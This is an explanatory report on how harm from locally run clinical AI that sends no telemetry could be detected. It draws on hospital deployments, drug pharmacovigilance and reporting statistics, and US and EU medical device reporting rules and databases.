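# Safety monitoring of clinical AI that runs locally and sends no data back

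## Clinical AI that runs inside the hospital and reports nothing back

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to support patient care. Some systems look for bleeding on a head scan or estimate how well a heart pumps. Others use large language models, which learn to read and write from huge quantities of text, to summarise records, draft notes and suggest diagnoses. Many hospitals use these systems over the internet, and the vendor runs the model on its own computers. Other hospitals use local deployment, which means they run the model on computers they control, so its inputs and outputs stay inside the hospital.

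Local deployment protects patient data, but it can also remove the usual way a maker learns that its product is going wrong. Much commercial software automatically sends its maker telemetry, which is data on use, errors and performance. If a hospital blocks telemetry and its model begins to miss one tumour in five, neither the company that trained the model nor the authority that regulates medical devices will see it happen. The central problem of safety monitoring in these hospitals is whether anyone can still find such a fault, and how.

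### Three set-ups

Some hospitals run the software on their own server and let the vendor keep a link to it. Patient records stay in the hospital, while the vendor receives usage counts, crash reports and version numbers and sends back updates. This arrangement suits a hospital with few engineers because the vendor can diagnose a fault without a visit. In one variant, a cloud provider trains the model and the hospital only runs it. In *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the options open to Chinese hospitals and noted that this split lowers hardware costs but makes performance depend heavily on a stable network.

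A hospital can also run the software on an internal server that reads from the patient record but sends nothing to the vendor. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes such a system at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. Its assistant uses Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The parts that fetch patient documents and answer questions need no outbound internet connection. One component connects to a private cloud store of administrative documents outside the hospital, but that component handles no patient data.

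An air-gapped computer has no network connection to the outside. Data and updates move only by hand, for instance on a drive that a technician carries in. Hospitals choose this for security, or because their connection is poor and they need to keep working if it fails for half a day. The maker of an air-gapped product may never learn whether anyone installed an update it shipped.

Privacy law accounts for much of the move to local deployment. Under German data protection law, hospitals can use only locally run models for tumour documentation, according to *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, which tested such models on urologists' notes. Lv and colleagues attribute the same preference in China to government policy and the difficulty of removing patients' identities from records before sending them elsewhere. Saint-Luc also wanted control, because its team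 judged that vendors' services did not allow the customisation and validation it needed for safe daily use.

Saint-Luc's server cost $400,000, though Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model on hardware costing less than $50,000. A hospital that uses a cloud service avoids buying hardware, but the fees may eventually exceed the cost of local deployment. Lv and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight language model released in January 2025, costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a year for a version with 7 billion parameters and at least 2 million yuan for the full version with 671 billion.

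Budgets therefore partly determine which model a hospital gets. Of ten Chinese hospitals at various levels of the system, two ran the full version, three ran a version with 70 billion parameters, four ran one with 32 billion, and one ran both of the smaller sizes. All ten count as users of "DeepSeek-R1", so a report of harm that gave only that name would not distinguish between models of quite different ability.

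### What telemetry supplies

A maker with a vendor link can receive use counts, the software version at each site, error reports, summary statistics on the inputs, and user corrections. Without this data, the maker cannot tell how many patients its product has been used on, or whether a site that complained has installed a recent fix.

A hospital can still keep this data itself. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that six Canadian hospitals have installed to run imaging models on their own machines without exporting data. The Montreal Heart Institute uses it on angiograms, X-ray films of the heart's arteries, and keeps on site all the data a vendor would want.

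| Item | What a maker learns from it | What the Montreal Heart Institute holds |
|---|---|---|
| Use counts | How often the product runs | 607 jobs on 413 angiogram studies, 6 June to 22 July 2026 |
| Errors | How often it fails, and why | 92 failed jobs, all on studies without the type of image that the model reads |
| Software version | Which sites run a faulty release | The model version behind every output |
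| Input statistics | Whether patients or scanners have changed | A log of every input, which staff can check for change |
| User corrections | Where clinicians disagree with the output | 638 ratings in 13 weeks, 140 of them negative, 41 of those for a missed finding |

The use count matters most, because a count of harms gives no rate without the number of times people used the product. Suppose a maker hears of ten bleeds that its software missed. If the software has read 1,000 scans with a bleed on them, it has missed at least one in a hundred. If it has read 100,000, the same ten reports come to one known miss in ten thousand, and the product may well be better than the radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects reports on every kind of medical device, states in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that nobody can determine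 the incidence of an event from those reports alone, partly because they lack information on how often people use the devices.

Even a hospital with perfect logs has to choose the right denominator for each kind of failure. The Montreal software ran on every eligible angiogram, at 13 to 34 studies a day, but clinicians looked at a result in only about 50 procedures a month at first and about 110 a month half a year later. The number of runs is the right denominator for crashes, because any run can crash. A misleading output can hurt a patient only if somebody reads it and acts on it, so dividing such harms by the number of runs would make the product look several times safer than it is.

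Even when the maker receives no telemetry, the hospital often holds more data than a vendor would, because the patient's record also shows what happened next, such as a later scan, an operation or a death. The hospital can also see what kind of work staff give the model. Saint-Luc sorted 14,910 conversations, held by 1,028 users between May and October 2025, using the opening message and title without reading the replies. Finding specific information made up 36.8% of them, summaries 26.5%, note writing 20.7% and support for clinical decisions 11.0%. Nothing in the design sends those figures to Alibaba, which trained Qwen3.

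The hospital's own data is still incomplete where it depends on busy staff. In Saint-Luc's one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 5.8% of the assistant's replies. After the hospital-wide launch, the share fell below 1%, and Griot and colleagues doubt that ratings alone can support continuous supervision. In Montreal, the ratings covered 14.9% of reports, but Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look at flagged and disputed cases more often than routine ones, so the share of approving ratings (78.1%) doesn't measure accuracy.

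### Adverse events, malfunctions, drift and misuse

An adverse event is harm to a patient during care in which a product played a part, whether or not the product caused it. For example, a doctor asks a language model to draft a discharge letter, the draft gives a dose in grams instead of milligrams, the doctor signs it, and the patient takes an overdose. Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, say that clinicians overlook errors like this, and confusions of left and right, because the surrounding text reads so well. The overdose would still be an adverse event if the letter had been correct and a pharmacist had misread it, and an investigation would determine the cause.

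A malfunction is a product's failure to work as intended, whether or not it hurts anyone. During the Saint-Luc pilot, a physician noticed that a summary lacked pathology results. The hospital's data interface had not indexed them correctly, so the model never received them. A developer could have tested Qwen3 extensively without finding this fault, because it lay in the connection between the model and one hospital's records.

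Drift is a change after deployment in a model's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer, and it can make the model less accurate. For example, if a hospital replaces its CT scanner, the new images might have a slightly different texture, and a model trained on the old ones might start to miss small bleeds. The software would show no error message and would keep giving confident answers. Kadoury and colleagues call this kind of decline silent, and they list new scanners and changes in patients, imaging protocols and clinical behaviour as causes.

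Misuse is any use, accidental or deliberate, outside the purpose, patients or users for which the system is approved. Running a fracture detector on a child when it is approved only for adults is a clear example. Misuse is harder to identify with general-purpose tools. University Medicine Magdeburg, a German university hospital, gave staff a locally run version of Meta's open-weight Llama model. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 91 of its 322 registered users. Most uses were tasks such as letters, translations and scientific papers, but some health-care staff also used it for decision support. No one can tell whether that is misuse unless the tool's intended purpose has been written down.

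### Who can see what

Four parties are involved, and what the law requires of each is separate from what each can see. The model developer trains the model. The manufacturer, as device law defines it, puts a device on the market under its own name and is responsible for its safety. The hospital is the deployer, which means it uses the system in its work. The regulator decides which devices may be sold and collects reports about them.

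The developer of an open-weight model has the least information. It may know how many times people have downloaded the model, but it cannot tell from a download whether a hospital made it or for what purpose. The parameters are a file of numbers that cannot report anything, so any telemetry would have to come from the software around them. A manufacturer knows more because it has a list of customers, a record of the versions it shipped, and the complaints it receives. The regulator has the evidence that the manufacturer submitted for approval and any reports that arrive later. The FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* explains that in the United States, some of these reports come from companies and health-care facilities that must report, and others from clinicians and patients who report voluntarily. Neither the regulator nor a manufacturer without a vendor link can see the hospital's server.

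Hospital staff can see nearly everything about their own patients but have no view of patients elsewhere. An error that occurs once a year in each of forty hospitals will therefore look like bad luck in every one. A maker with telemetry from all forty could notice the pattern within months. If the AI runs purely locally, each case is fully documented, but only in the archive of the hospital where it happened.

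One organisation can also hold several of these roles. Saint-Luc assembled its assistant itself and notified the Belgian medicines agency of it as an in-house medical device, so there is no outside manufacturer to receive telemetry. Doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai led the development of Med-Go, a language model that now runs at 46 community health centres and more than 30 other major hospitals, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026). East Hospital is in effect the vendor to those sites, and it needs the same links as any other vendor to learn of an error there.

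### How common local deployment is

The most complete data come from China. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the official websites and WeChat accounts of the country's top 100 hospitals for announcements about DeepSeek models, up to 28 June 2025. They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. The first was on 10 February, less than a month after the model's release, and 37 were in place by 10 March.

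At least 37 of the 58 deployments were private, one of them alongside a cloud version. The announcements didn't specify how the other 21 were deployed. A supplier may still have a link to a private deployment, so some of the 37 may send data back. Hospitals intended 35 of the 58 deployments to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medication.

The hospitals published little about safety. They reported an assessment before use for 21 of the deployments, results for 13, and risks and countermeasures for 5. None explained how it had carried out its tests. The announcements omitted the model version for 32 deployments and the specialty for 41, so outsiders have little basis for judging misuse. The announced diagnostic accuracy of 90% to 100% also looks high, since published studies that checked DeepSeek's diagnoses against known answers found 62.0% to 88.9%. Jiang and colleagues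 could not explain the gap because the hospitals had not described their methods.

This evidence is limited because it comes entirely from public announcements. A hospital may have tested its model carefully without mentioning it on WeChat. Jiang and colleagues think most hospitals did not test carefully, because so little time passed between release and deployment. That inference is fair but not certain. The top 100 hospitals are also unlike the rest, and an announcement does not show that anyone uses the system.

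Other Chinese counts show a similar trend. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a letter published that April, reported that nearly 90 large hospitals had the model. Lv and colleagues looked at 20 top-ranked hospitals and the ten others up to March 2025, and found local deployment at all 24 whose method they could establish. The practice also reaches small clinics. In *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe versions with as few as 1.5 billion parameters as affordable for primary care.

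The more recent *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions. Of all respondents, 43.3% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 80.4% had never used it for clinical notes. This was a convenience sample, and the published figures do not separate local from cloud systems. Still, the gap between deployment and use for clinical notes is a good reason not to treat a count of installations as a denominator. Use will probably grow. People's Daily's *La inteligencia artificial médica profundiza sus raíces en hospitales de China* (2026) reports that national guidelines call for AI assistance in almost all of China's primary-care facilities by 2030.

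Elsewhere, the evidence comes mostly from single sites such as Brussels and Magdeburg, and from the six Canadian hospitals. Only two of those six were using their platform on current patients in mid-2026. None of these counts separates air-gapped systems from the rest. American figures are national but cover predictive AI of every kind, wherever it runs. The US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Half of those hospitals had models they had developed themselves, and 79% monitored models after introducing them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*. A smaller share monitored all or most of their models.

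## How drug safety finds harm from voluntary reports

Medicines send no data back to their makers. Without such data, drug regulators find harm through pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. Much of this work relies on spontaneous reports, which clinicians, patients and companies submit when they suspect that a medicine has hurt someone. When a hospital runs AI on its own server, the AI's maker is in much the same position as a drug company, so decades of drug reports give some idea of how much harm spontaneous reporting can find.

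### From one patient to a warning

In May 2023, the FDA approved Veozah, a tablet for hot flashes during menopause. One patient, whose liver tests were normal before starting the drug, was tired, nauseous and jaundiced within 40 days, and one liver enzyme had risen to more than ten times its normal level. The prescriber looked for other causes with an ultrasound scan and tests for viral hepatitis, and found none. The patient stopped taking the drug and recovered. The FDA (2024) reviewed a report of the case, concluded that Veozah had caused the injury, and in September 2024 added a warning and extra blood tests to the prescribing information. That December it upgraded the warning to a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

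Before a company can submit a report to a regulator, the report must give at least one suspected reaction or other safety observation and at least one suspect medicine, and show that a particular patient and a particular reporter exist. These requirements are in the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the current international standard, which EMA has applied since 18 March 2026. An age or a set of initials is enough to identify the patient, but a report that "twenty patients felt ill" does not count as a case. Some regulators also want reports of medication errors caught in time, and those reports don't need a patient.

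If the reaction is serious and the product information doesn't mention it, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of having all four items. "Serious" covers death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, birth defects, and other events that doctors judge similarly important.

The company keeps the reporter's own words and codes the reaction with a term from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so a computer can group cases that people described differently. But EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that a doctor with one patient and no specialist opinion may be unable to choose between two closely related terms, so reports of the same harm can end up under different codes.

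The coded report then goes into a national or regional database. The FDA is merging its databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products into one platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. According to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, the agency receives about 6 million reports a year and now publishes them in real time instead of quarterly, but it is unclear how the FDA will check whether the reports are credible.

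Regulators search these databases for signals, which are patterns in reports or other data that suggest a new risk and justify investigation. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes how staff detect a possible signal and check whether the evidence is worth pursuing. If it is, they pass the signal to a committee, which assesses all the available data and recommends any action.

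Few reports lead to regulatory action. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts nearly 1.8 million reports added to the EU's database in 2025. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals that year from the database and other sources, such as journals. EMA's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 27 of which came from national regulators. Of the 71 signals the committee assessed in 2024, 32 led to changes in product information and 14 to a recommendation of routine monitoring, according to a summary by Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences.

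### Judging cause

Doctors can seldom prove that a drug caused one patient's harm, so assessors grade the evidence. They ask whether the harm began at a plausible time after the patient took the drug, whether another illness or medicine could explain it, and whether it eased when the patient stopped. The strongest evidence often comes from rechallenge, which means giving the patient the drug again to see whether the harm returns. Doctors avoid rechallenge if the harm was dangerous.

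A signal typically requires more than one report, according to *Clinical assessment*, a guide from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyses reports from around the world. Veozah was an exception, probably because the case was well documented and the FDA already knew the drug could raise liver values.

A larger set of reports can help establish cause, as it did for two common allergy medicines, cetirizine and levocetirizine. The FDA (2025) collected 209 reports of itching, often severe, in people who had stopped taking them, usually after months or years of daily use. Patients themselves submitted 87% of the reports. The itching began within one to five days of stopping. In 93 cases, the patient restarted the medicine and stopped again, and the itching came back in 92 of them, which is strong evidence that stopping the medicine caused it.

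The FDA announced a warning in May 2025, nearly 30 years after it first approved cetirizine, but it still could not say how likely the itching was. Americans bought more than 60 million packages of the two medicines without a prescription in 2022, so the problem seems rare. But nobody knows how many people stopped taking them, or how many itched and never reported it.

### Counting reports

Nobody can read millions of reports with equal care, so regulators use statistics to decide which ones deserve a closer look. The usual method, disproportionality analysis, starts from a simple assumption. If a product does not cause a problem, that problem should make up about the same share of its reports as of the reports on everything else. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, a study of slow-developing drug reactions, uses a table with four cells, and each report counts in only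 one of them:

| | Reports that name the problem | Reports that name only other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the problem's share of reports on the product by its share of reports on all other products:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, meaning reports that name the problem divided by reports that don't:

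ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (a × d) / (b × c)

Suppose a database holds 100 reports on one product, 12 of which mention a given problem, and 10,000 reports on all other products, 200 of which mention it. Then a is 12, b is 88, c is 200 and d is 9,800. The PRR is 12% divided by 2%, or 6.0. The ROR is (12 × 9,800) / (88 × 200), or about 6.7.

A few chance reports can produce a large ratio, so analysts also calculate a margin of error. The 95% confidence limits of the ROR are exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)), which gives 3.6 and 12.4 here. With only 3 relevant reports out of 25, the ROR would still be 6.7, but the limits would widen to 2.0 and 22.5. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two drugs for a blood cancer, flagged a reaction if it had at least three reports and a lower limit above 1, criteria that both versions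 of the example would meet.

Neither ratio measures how often a product's users are harmed. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that spontaneous reports contain no information on people who used a product and came to no harm. The 12 reports could come from 1,000 uses or a million, and the PRR would be 6.0 either way.

The ratios also move when nothing about the product's safety has changed. If users send in 300 more reports about slow log-ins, the problem's share falls from 12% to 3% and the PRR from 6.0 to 1.5. If instead another, much worse product brings in 800 reports of the same problem, the PRR falls from 6.0 to 1.3. A high ratio is still a reasonable guide to where to look, since the ratios correlate, as EMA notes, with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies.

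### How much goes unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers search intensively for drug reactions, for instance in patient records, and then check how many were reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. Doctors also failed to report most of the more serious reactions, with a median of 95% unreported in five hospital studies.

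Recent studies also find low reporting, even where the law requires it. Swiss clinicians, for example, must report serious reactions. In *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026) used diagnosis codes to find patients admitted to four Swiss hospitals because of a drug. They estimated about 500 such admissions a year, but the hospitals had been sending in only about 18 reports a year on drug reactions of every kind. The comparison probably overstates under-reporting somewhat, because 28% of the cases they found were poisonings, which a doctor may not think of as a drug reaction. Time alone doesn't explain the gap, since compiling and sending a confirmed case took a median of eight minutes.

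Canada has required hospitals to report serious drug reactions since December 2019. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, reviewed 500 patient records from one Quebec hospital, half from before 2020 and half from after. They found 302 serious adverse events and no sign that anyone had reported any of them. The hospital sent 76 reports from about 32,000 stays in the two years after the law took effect, but none concerned the sampled events. The study counted adverse events whether or not a drug had caused them, so some of the 302 may not have needed a report.

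Multiplying the reports by a fixed number would not reliably recover the true total, because the share of reactions that gets reported varies widely. Hazell and Shakir's median implies about 17 reactions for every report, but the middle half of their studies implies anything from 6 to 50. The share also depends on the reaction and the place. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which 4% of cases of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national programme, and an Australian hospital that reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions.

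*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why clinicians don't report adverse reactions. In 86.2% of the studies, some clinicians did not know what to report or how, and in 84.6% some put off reporting or lacked the time or interest. Others feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion, or thought it nearly impossible to tell whether a drug had caused the reaction. Training increases reporting, but the effect fades, so hospitals would have to repeat the training.

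Reports can also surge for reasons unrelated to safety. EMA's examples include publicity about an unfounded scare, a rapid rise in use after a launch, and duplicate reports of one case. A faulty batch of tablets can cause the same kind of surge, and a faulty software release might too. A regulator who saw only the count could not tell a surge caused by a faulty release from one caused by publicity.

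### How far the comparison with AI holds

An investigator can usually identify what a patient took from the brand name and strength. A locally run model is harder to identify because its name may stay the same after the hospital retrains it on its own records, compresses it to fit a cheaper server or rewrites its standing instructions. Vague names cause trouble with drugs too. Weber and colleagues had to exclude three admissions because the records did not identify the drug well enough, including one attributed to an "Ayurvedic medication". A report that attributes harm to "DeepSeek-R1" without giving the model's size is similarly vague.

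Uncertain identity also weakens the statistics. If reports on five altered copies of a model share one name, the reports on the four sound copies can hide a fault in the fifth, and if each copy has its own name, none may reach three reports. The comparison group would also be less varied than it is for drugs. A drug database covers thousands of products with very different side effects, but a database of AI that reads scans would consist largely of complaints about missed findings, so a product that missed far too many could have a PRR close to 1.

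Doctors usually know what dose they prescribed, and harm that increases with the dose is evidence that the drug caused it. For AI, the closest equivalent to dose is how much a clinician relied on the output, which hospitals rarely record. In Montreal, clinicians opened only some of the results, so many patients in effect received no dose.

A prescription also leaves the drug's name in the patient's record. A model may leave no such record when it moves a scan down the reading list or drafts a summary that another doctor relies on a week later. The doctor who treats the resulting harm then has no reason to suspect the model, and so won't file a spontaneous report. Patients could fill this gap for the allergy medicines because they knew which tablets they had stopped taking. They are unlikely to do so for models, since few people know what software read their scan.

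Missed diagnoses are the hardest harm to detect from voluntary reports. If a model overlooks a small tumour, the patient feels no different that day, and when the cancer appears two years later it looks like the ordinary course of the disease. One standard test of cause is whether the harm subsides when the product is stopped, but stopping the model does not make the tumour go away. To find the error, someone has to go back to the first scan and see that the tumour was already visible. The nearest equivalent in drug safety is a medicine that fails to work, and drug safety monitoring is weak there too. Under the guideline EMA adopted, companies must record such failures, but if the patient had no other reaction, they need to report them individually only where local rules require it.

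Voluntary reporting works better for errors that a clinician can see on the screen, such as a wrong dose in a draft letter or an allergy that the patient doesn't have. The clinician knows which tool produced the text and can often correct it before it does harm. A reporting system for AI could accept reports of these near misses without requiring an affected patient, as some drug regulators already do for medication errors. It would still provide little information about a scan reader that misses more tumours each month without clinicians noticing.

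### Running the case again

The cause of harm can be much easier to judge for AI than for drugs. If the hospital has kept the input and the exact version of the model, an investigator can run the case again without putting anyone at risk. The closest equivalent in drug safety is rechallenge, which means giving the patient the drug again. But the patient's body may have changed since the first dose, and no responsible doctor would repeat a drug that had caused severe liver damage. The investigator of an AI case can also change one thing at a time. If a model misses a bleed on a scan from a new scanner but finds it once the image has been adjusted to resemble images from the old scanner, the new scanner is a likely cause.

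Rerunning the model can show that it makes an error on a given input, but not that the error hurt the patient. To establish harm, the investigator needs to know whether a clinician saw the output, whether it changed the treatment, and whether different treatment would have helped.

Reruns can also mislead. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce a correct answer one time and a dangerous one the next. If a model gives the wrong dose in one run out of 20, a single rerun has a 95% chance of giving the right dose, and ten reruns have a 60% chance of showing no error. An investigator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error. Switching off the randomness makes the output more repeatable, but the investigator is then testing the model under different settings from those the clinician used.

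Many hospital AI assistants search the patient's record before they answer, and the record keeps growing. Suppose an assistant misses signs of sepsis on Monday and the laboratory confirms the infection on Wednesday. If an investigator repeats the question on Friday, the assistant may find the laboratory result and answer correctly. The rerun is a fair test only if it uses the documents that the assistant retrieved on Monday, as they were then.

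Missing inputs can mislead an investigator about the cause of an error. When the Brussels summary lacked pathology results, rerunning the stored input would have reproduced the omission and made the model seem to be at fault. Repeating the request after the hospital had repaired its data interface would have produced a complete summary and made the physician seem mistaken. To find the cause, an investigator would have to compare what the model received with what the patient's record contained at the time.

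## Medical device reporting and what it has caught about AI

In the United States and the European Union, software that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment usually counts as a medical device. Device law requires some harms to be reported, so regulators don't have to rely only on voluntary reports. It also requires reports of some faults that have not yet hurt anyone, which should help with software whose errors clinicians often catch in time.

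### Who must report, and by when

In the United States, reporting often starts at the hospital. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient facilities must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who the manufacturer is. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage. Physicians' offices are exempt from these requirements.

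A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. A malfunction counts if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). A reportable event can also involve a user's mistake. But a hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, even if it was dangerous, though hospital staff are the people most likely to see it.

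The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts the main reporting duty on manufacturers, who must report serious incidents to a national authority. These are faults that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health. The regulation requires governments to encourage clinicians and patients to report, but it doesn't oblige hospitals to do so. National law can add that duty, as Germany's does.

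| Who reports | What | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| US importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| US manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
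| EU manufacturer | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU manufacturer | Significant rise in less serious incidents | National authority | No fixed limit |

Nearly all these time limits run from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event. *21 CFR Part 803*, the US regulation on device reports, defines that as the point when an employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. At a hospital, it is when medical staff have that information. A manufacturer that has not heard about an event therefore has no deadline for reporting it.

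### Why gradual loss of accuracy seldom leads to a report

Suppose a program detected 95% of brain bleeds when the FDA cleared it. At a hospital that sees 200 bleeds a year, it misses about 10. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, the detection rate falls to 90%, and the program misses about 20. No one can tell which 10 are extra, because each looks like an error that was expected from the start. US rules require the hospital to report a serious injury if a miss contributed to it, but they don't require anyone to report the fall in the detection rate.

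Babic and colleagues show the same problem with predicted probabilities. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it. Detecting this requires comparing all 100 predictions with the eventual diagnoses, but the reporting system takes in one event at a time.

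A useless product can also go unreported to the regulator. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that emergency doctors find unhelpful and ignore. The doctors have no injury to report and little reason to call the manufacturer.

European law comes closer to covering drift. It counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and it requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if that rise could change the balance of benefit and risk. The bleed detector's decline could qualify, but to notice it the manufacturer would need to know how many bleeds were in the scans the program analyzed and how many of them it missed, and a hospital that blocks telemetry sends neither number.

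The codes on US reports don't separate drift from other faults either. openFDA, the FDA's public data service, lists 156,996 device reports received between April and August 2026 under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". That code would fit both a missed tumour and a faulty glucose strip. Another 11,850 reports had the code for a computer software problem, and in 15,295 the reporter chose a code meaning that no suitable code existed.

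Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about substantial changes in their training data or in the conditions in which hospitals use their devices. They concede that patients and inputs can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. Manufacturers usually won't know about such changes when the software runs on a hospital's own server, so the proposal would help least there unless hospitals also had to report them.

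### MAUDE and its successor

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and has published them since 1999 in a database called MAUDE. In March 2026, it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace MAUDE and six other databases. The seven older databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the FDA expects the change to save about $120 million over five years.

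The device reports were due to move by the end of May 2026, but the work ran late. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements*, a page for companies that file device reports electronically, gave 27 July as the date for connecting their filing system to AEMS. The page still listed the change as upcoming on 21 September. In early September, the FDA still described the public AEMS dashboard as containing reports on drugs and biologics. The Capitol Forum was also still using the old source, MAUDE, for its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published on 18 August. The filing system may have switched over on time, but the public device data had apparently not moved by September.

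The new system, AEMS, should make reports easier to search. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized*, a law firm's guide for companies, notes that AEMS holds reports since 1986 and can chart them, while MAUDE covers only the last ten years and has no charting tools. The launch doesn't change what companies must report, so faults that produce no report under MAUDE will still be missing from AEMS.

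It also won't fix late or incomplete reports. Manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to Regulatory Focus. A study in the BMJ, a medical journal, examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. MedTech Dive reports that 71% arrived on time and 9.1% arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could reduce much of the late reporting by pressing a few companies.

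Some manufacturers also combine many events in one summary report. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended one such programme, but according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), it continued the practice through exemptions it never made public. Another BMJ study, published in November 2026 and described in the article, found that 38% of summary reports gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11%, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from counts.

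Both BMJ studies covered medical devices of every kind, and neither shows whether AI companies do better or worse. Many AI devices qualify for a separate scheme that allows summary reports of malfunctions. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 552 of the 903 devices they studied qualified.

### What researchers found in the reports

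Three recent studies matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its reports or recalls. Babic and colleagues focused on the reports' content. Ren and colleagues looked for features that predict a recall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared the evidence manufacturers gave before clearance with what happened afterwards.

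| | Babic and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 823 | 691 | 903 |
| Period of FDA clearance | 2010 to 2023 | September 1995 to July 2023 | November 1995 to August 2024 |
| Reports found | 943 | 489 | Not given |
| Devices with a report in MAUDE | Not given | 36 (5.2%) | 52 (5.8%) |
| Recalled devices | Not studied | 40 (5.8%) | 43 (4.8%) |

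Babic and colleagues started from about 950 authorised devices and ended with 823. They found nearly twice as many reports as Lin and colleagues did in a similar group of products. The most likely reason is that the teams matched reports to devices in different ways. A report may give a company's name, a brand name or a clearance number, so the totals are rough.

Two products account for 63% of Babic and colleagues' 943 reports. One is a bioMérieux laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319 reports), and the other is a DarioHealth glucose meter that works with a phone app (275). Neither reads scans or drafts notes. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the four largest product codes in their table account for only 82%. The reports are still highly concentrated in a few products, and they contain little about most AI products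 in hospitals.

The number of reports doesn't show how dangerous a product is. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have more reports because they are more diligent than others, and some of the glucose meter reports describe users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A system that lets staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

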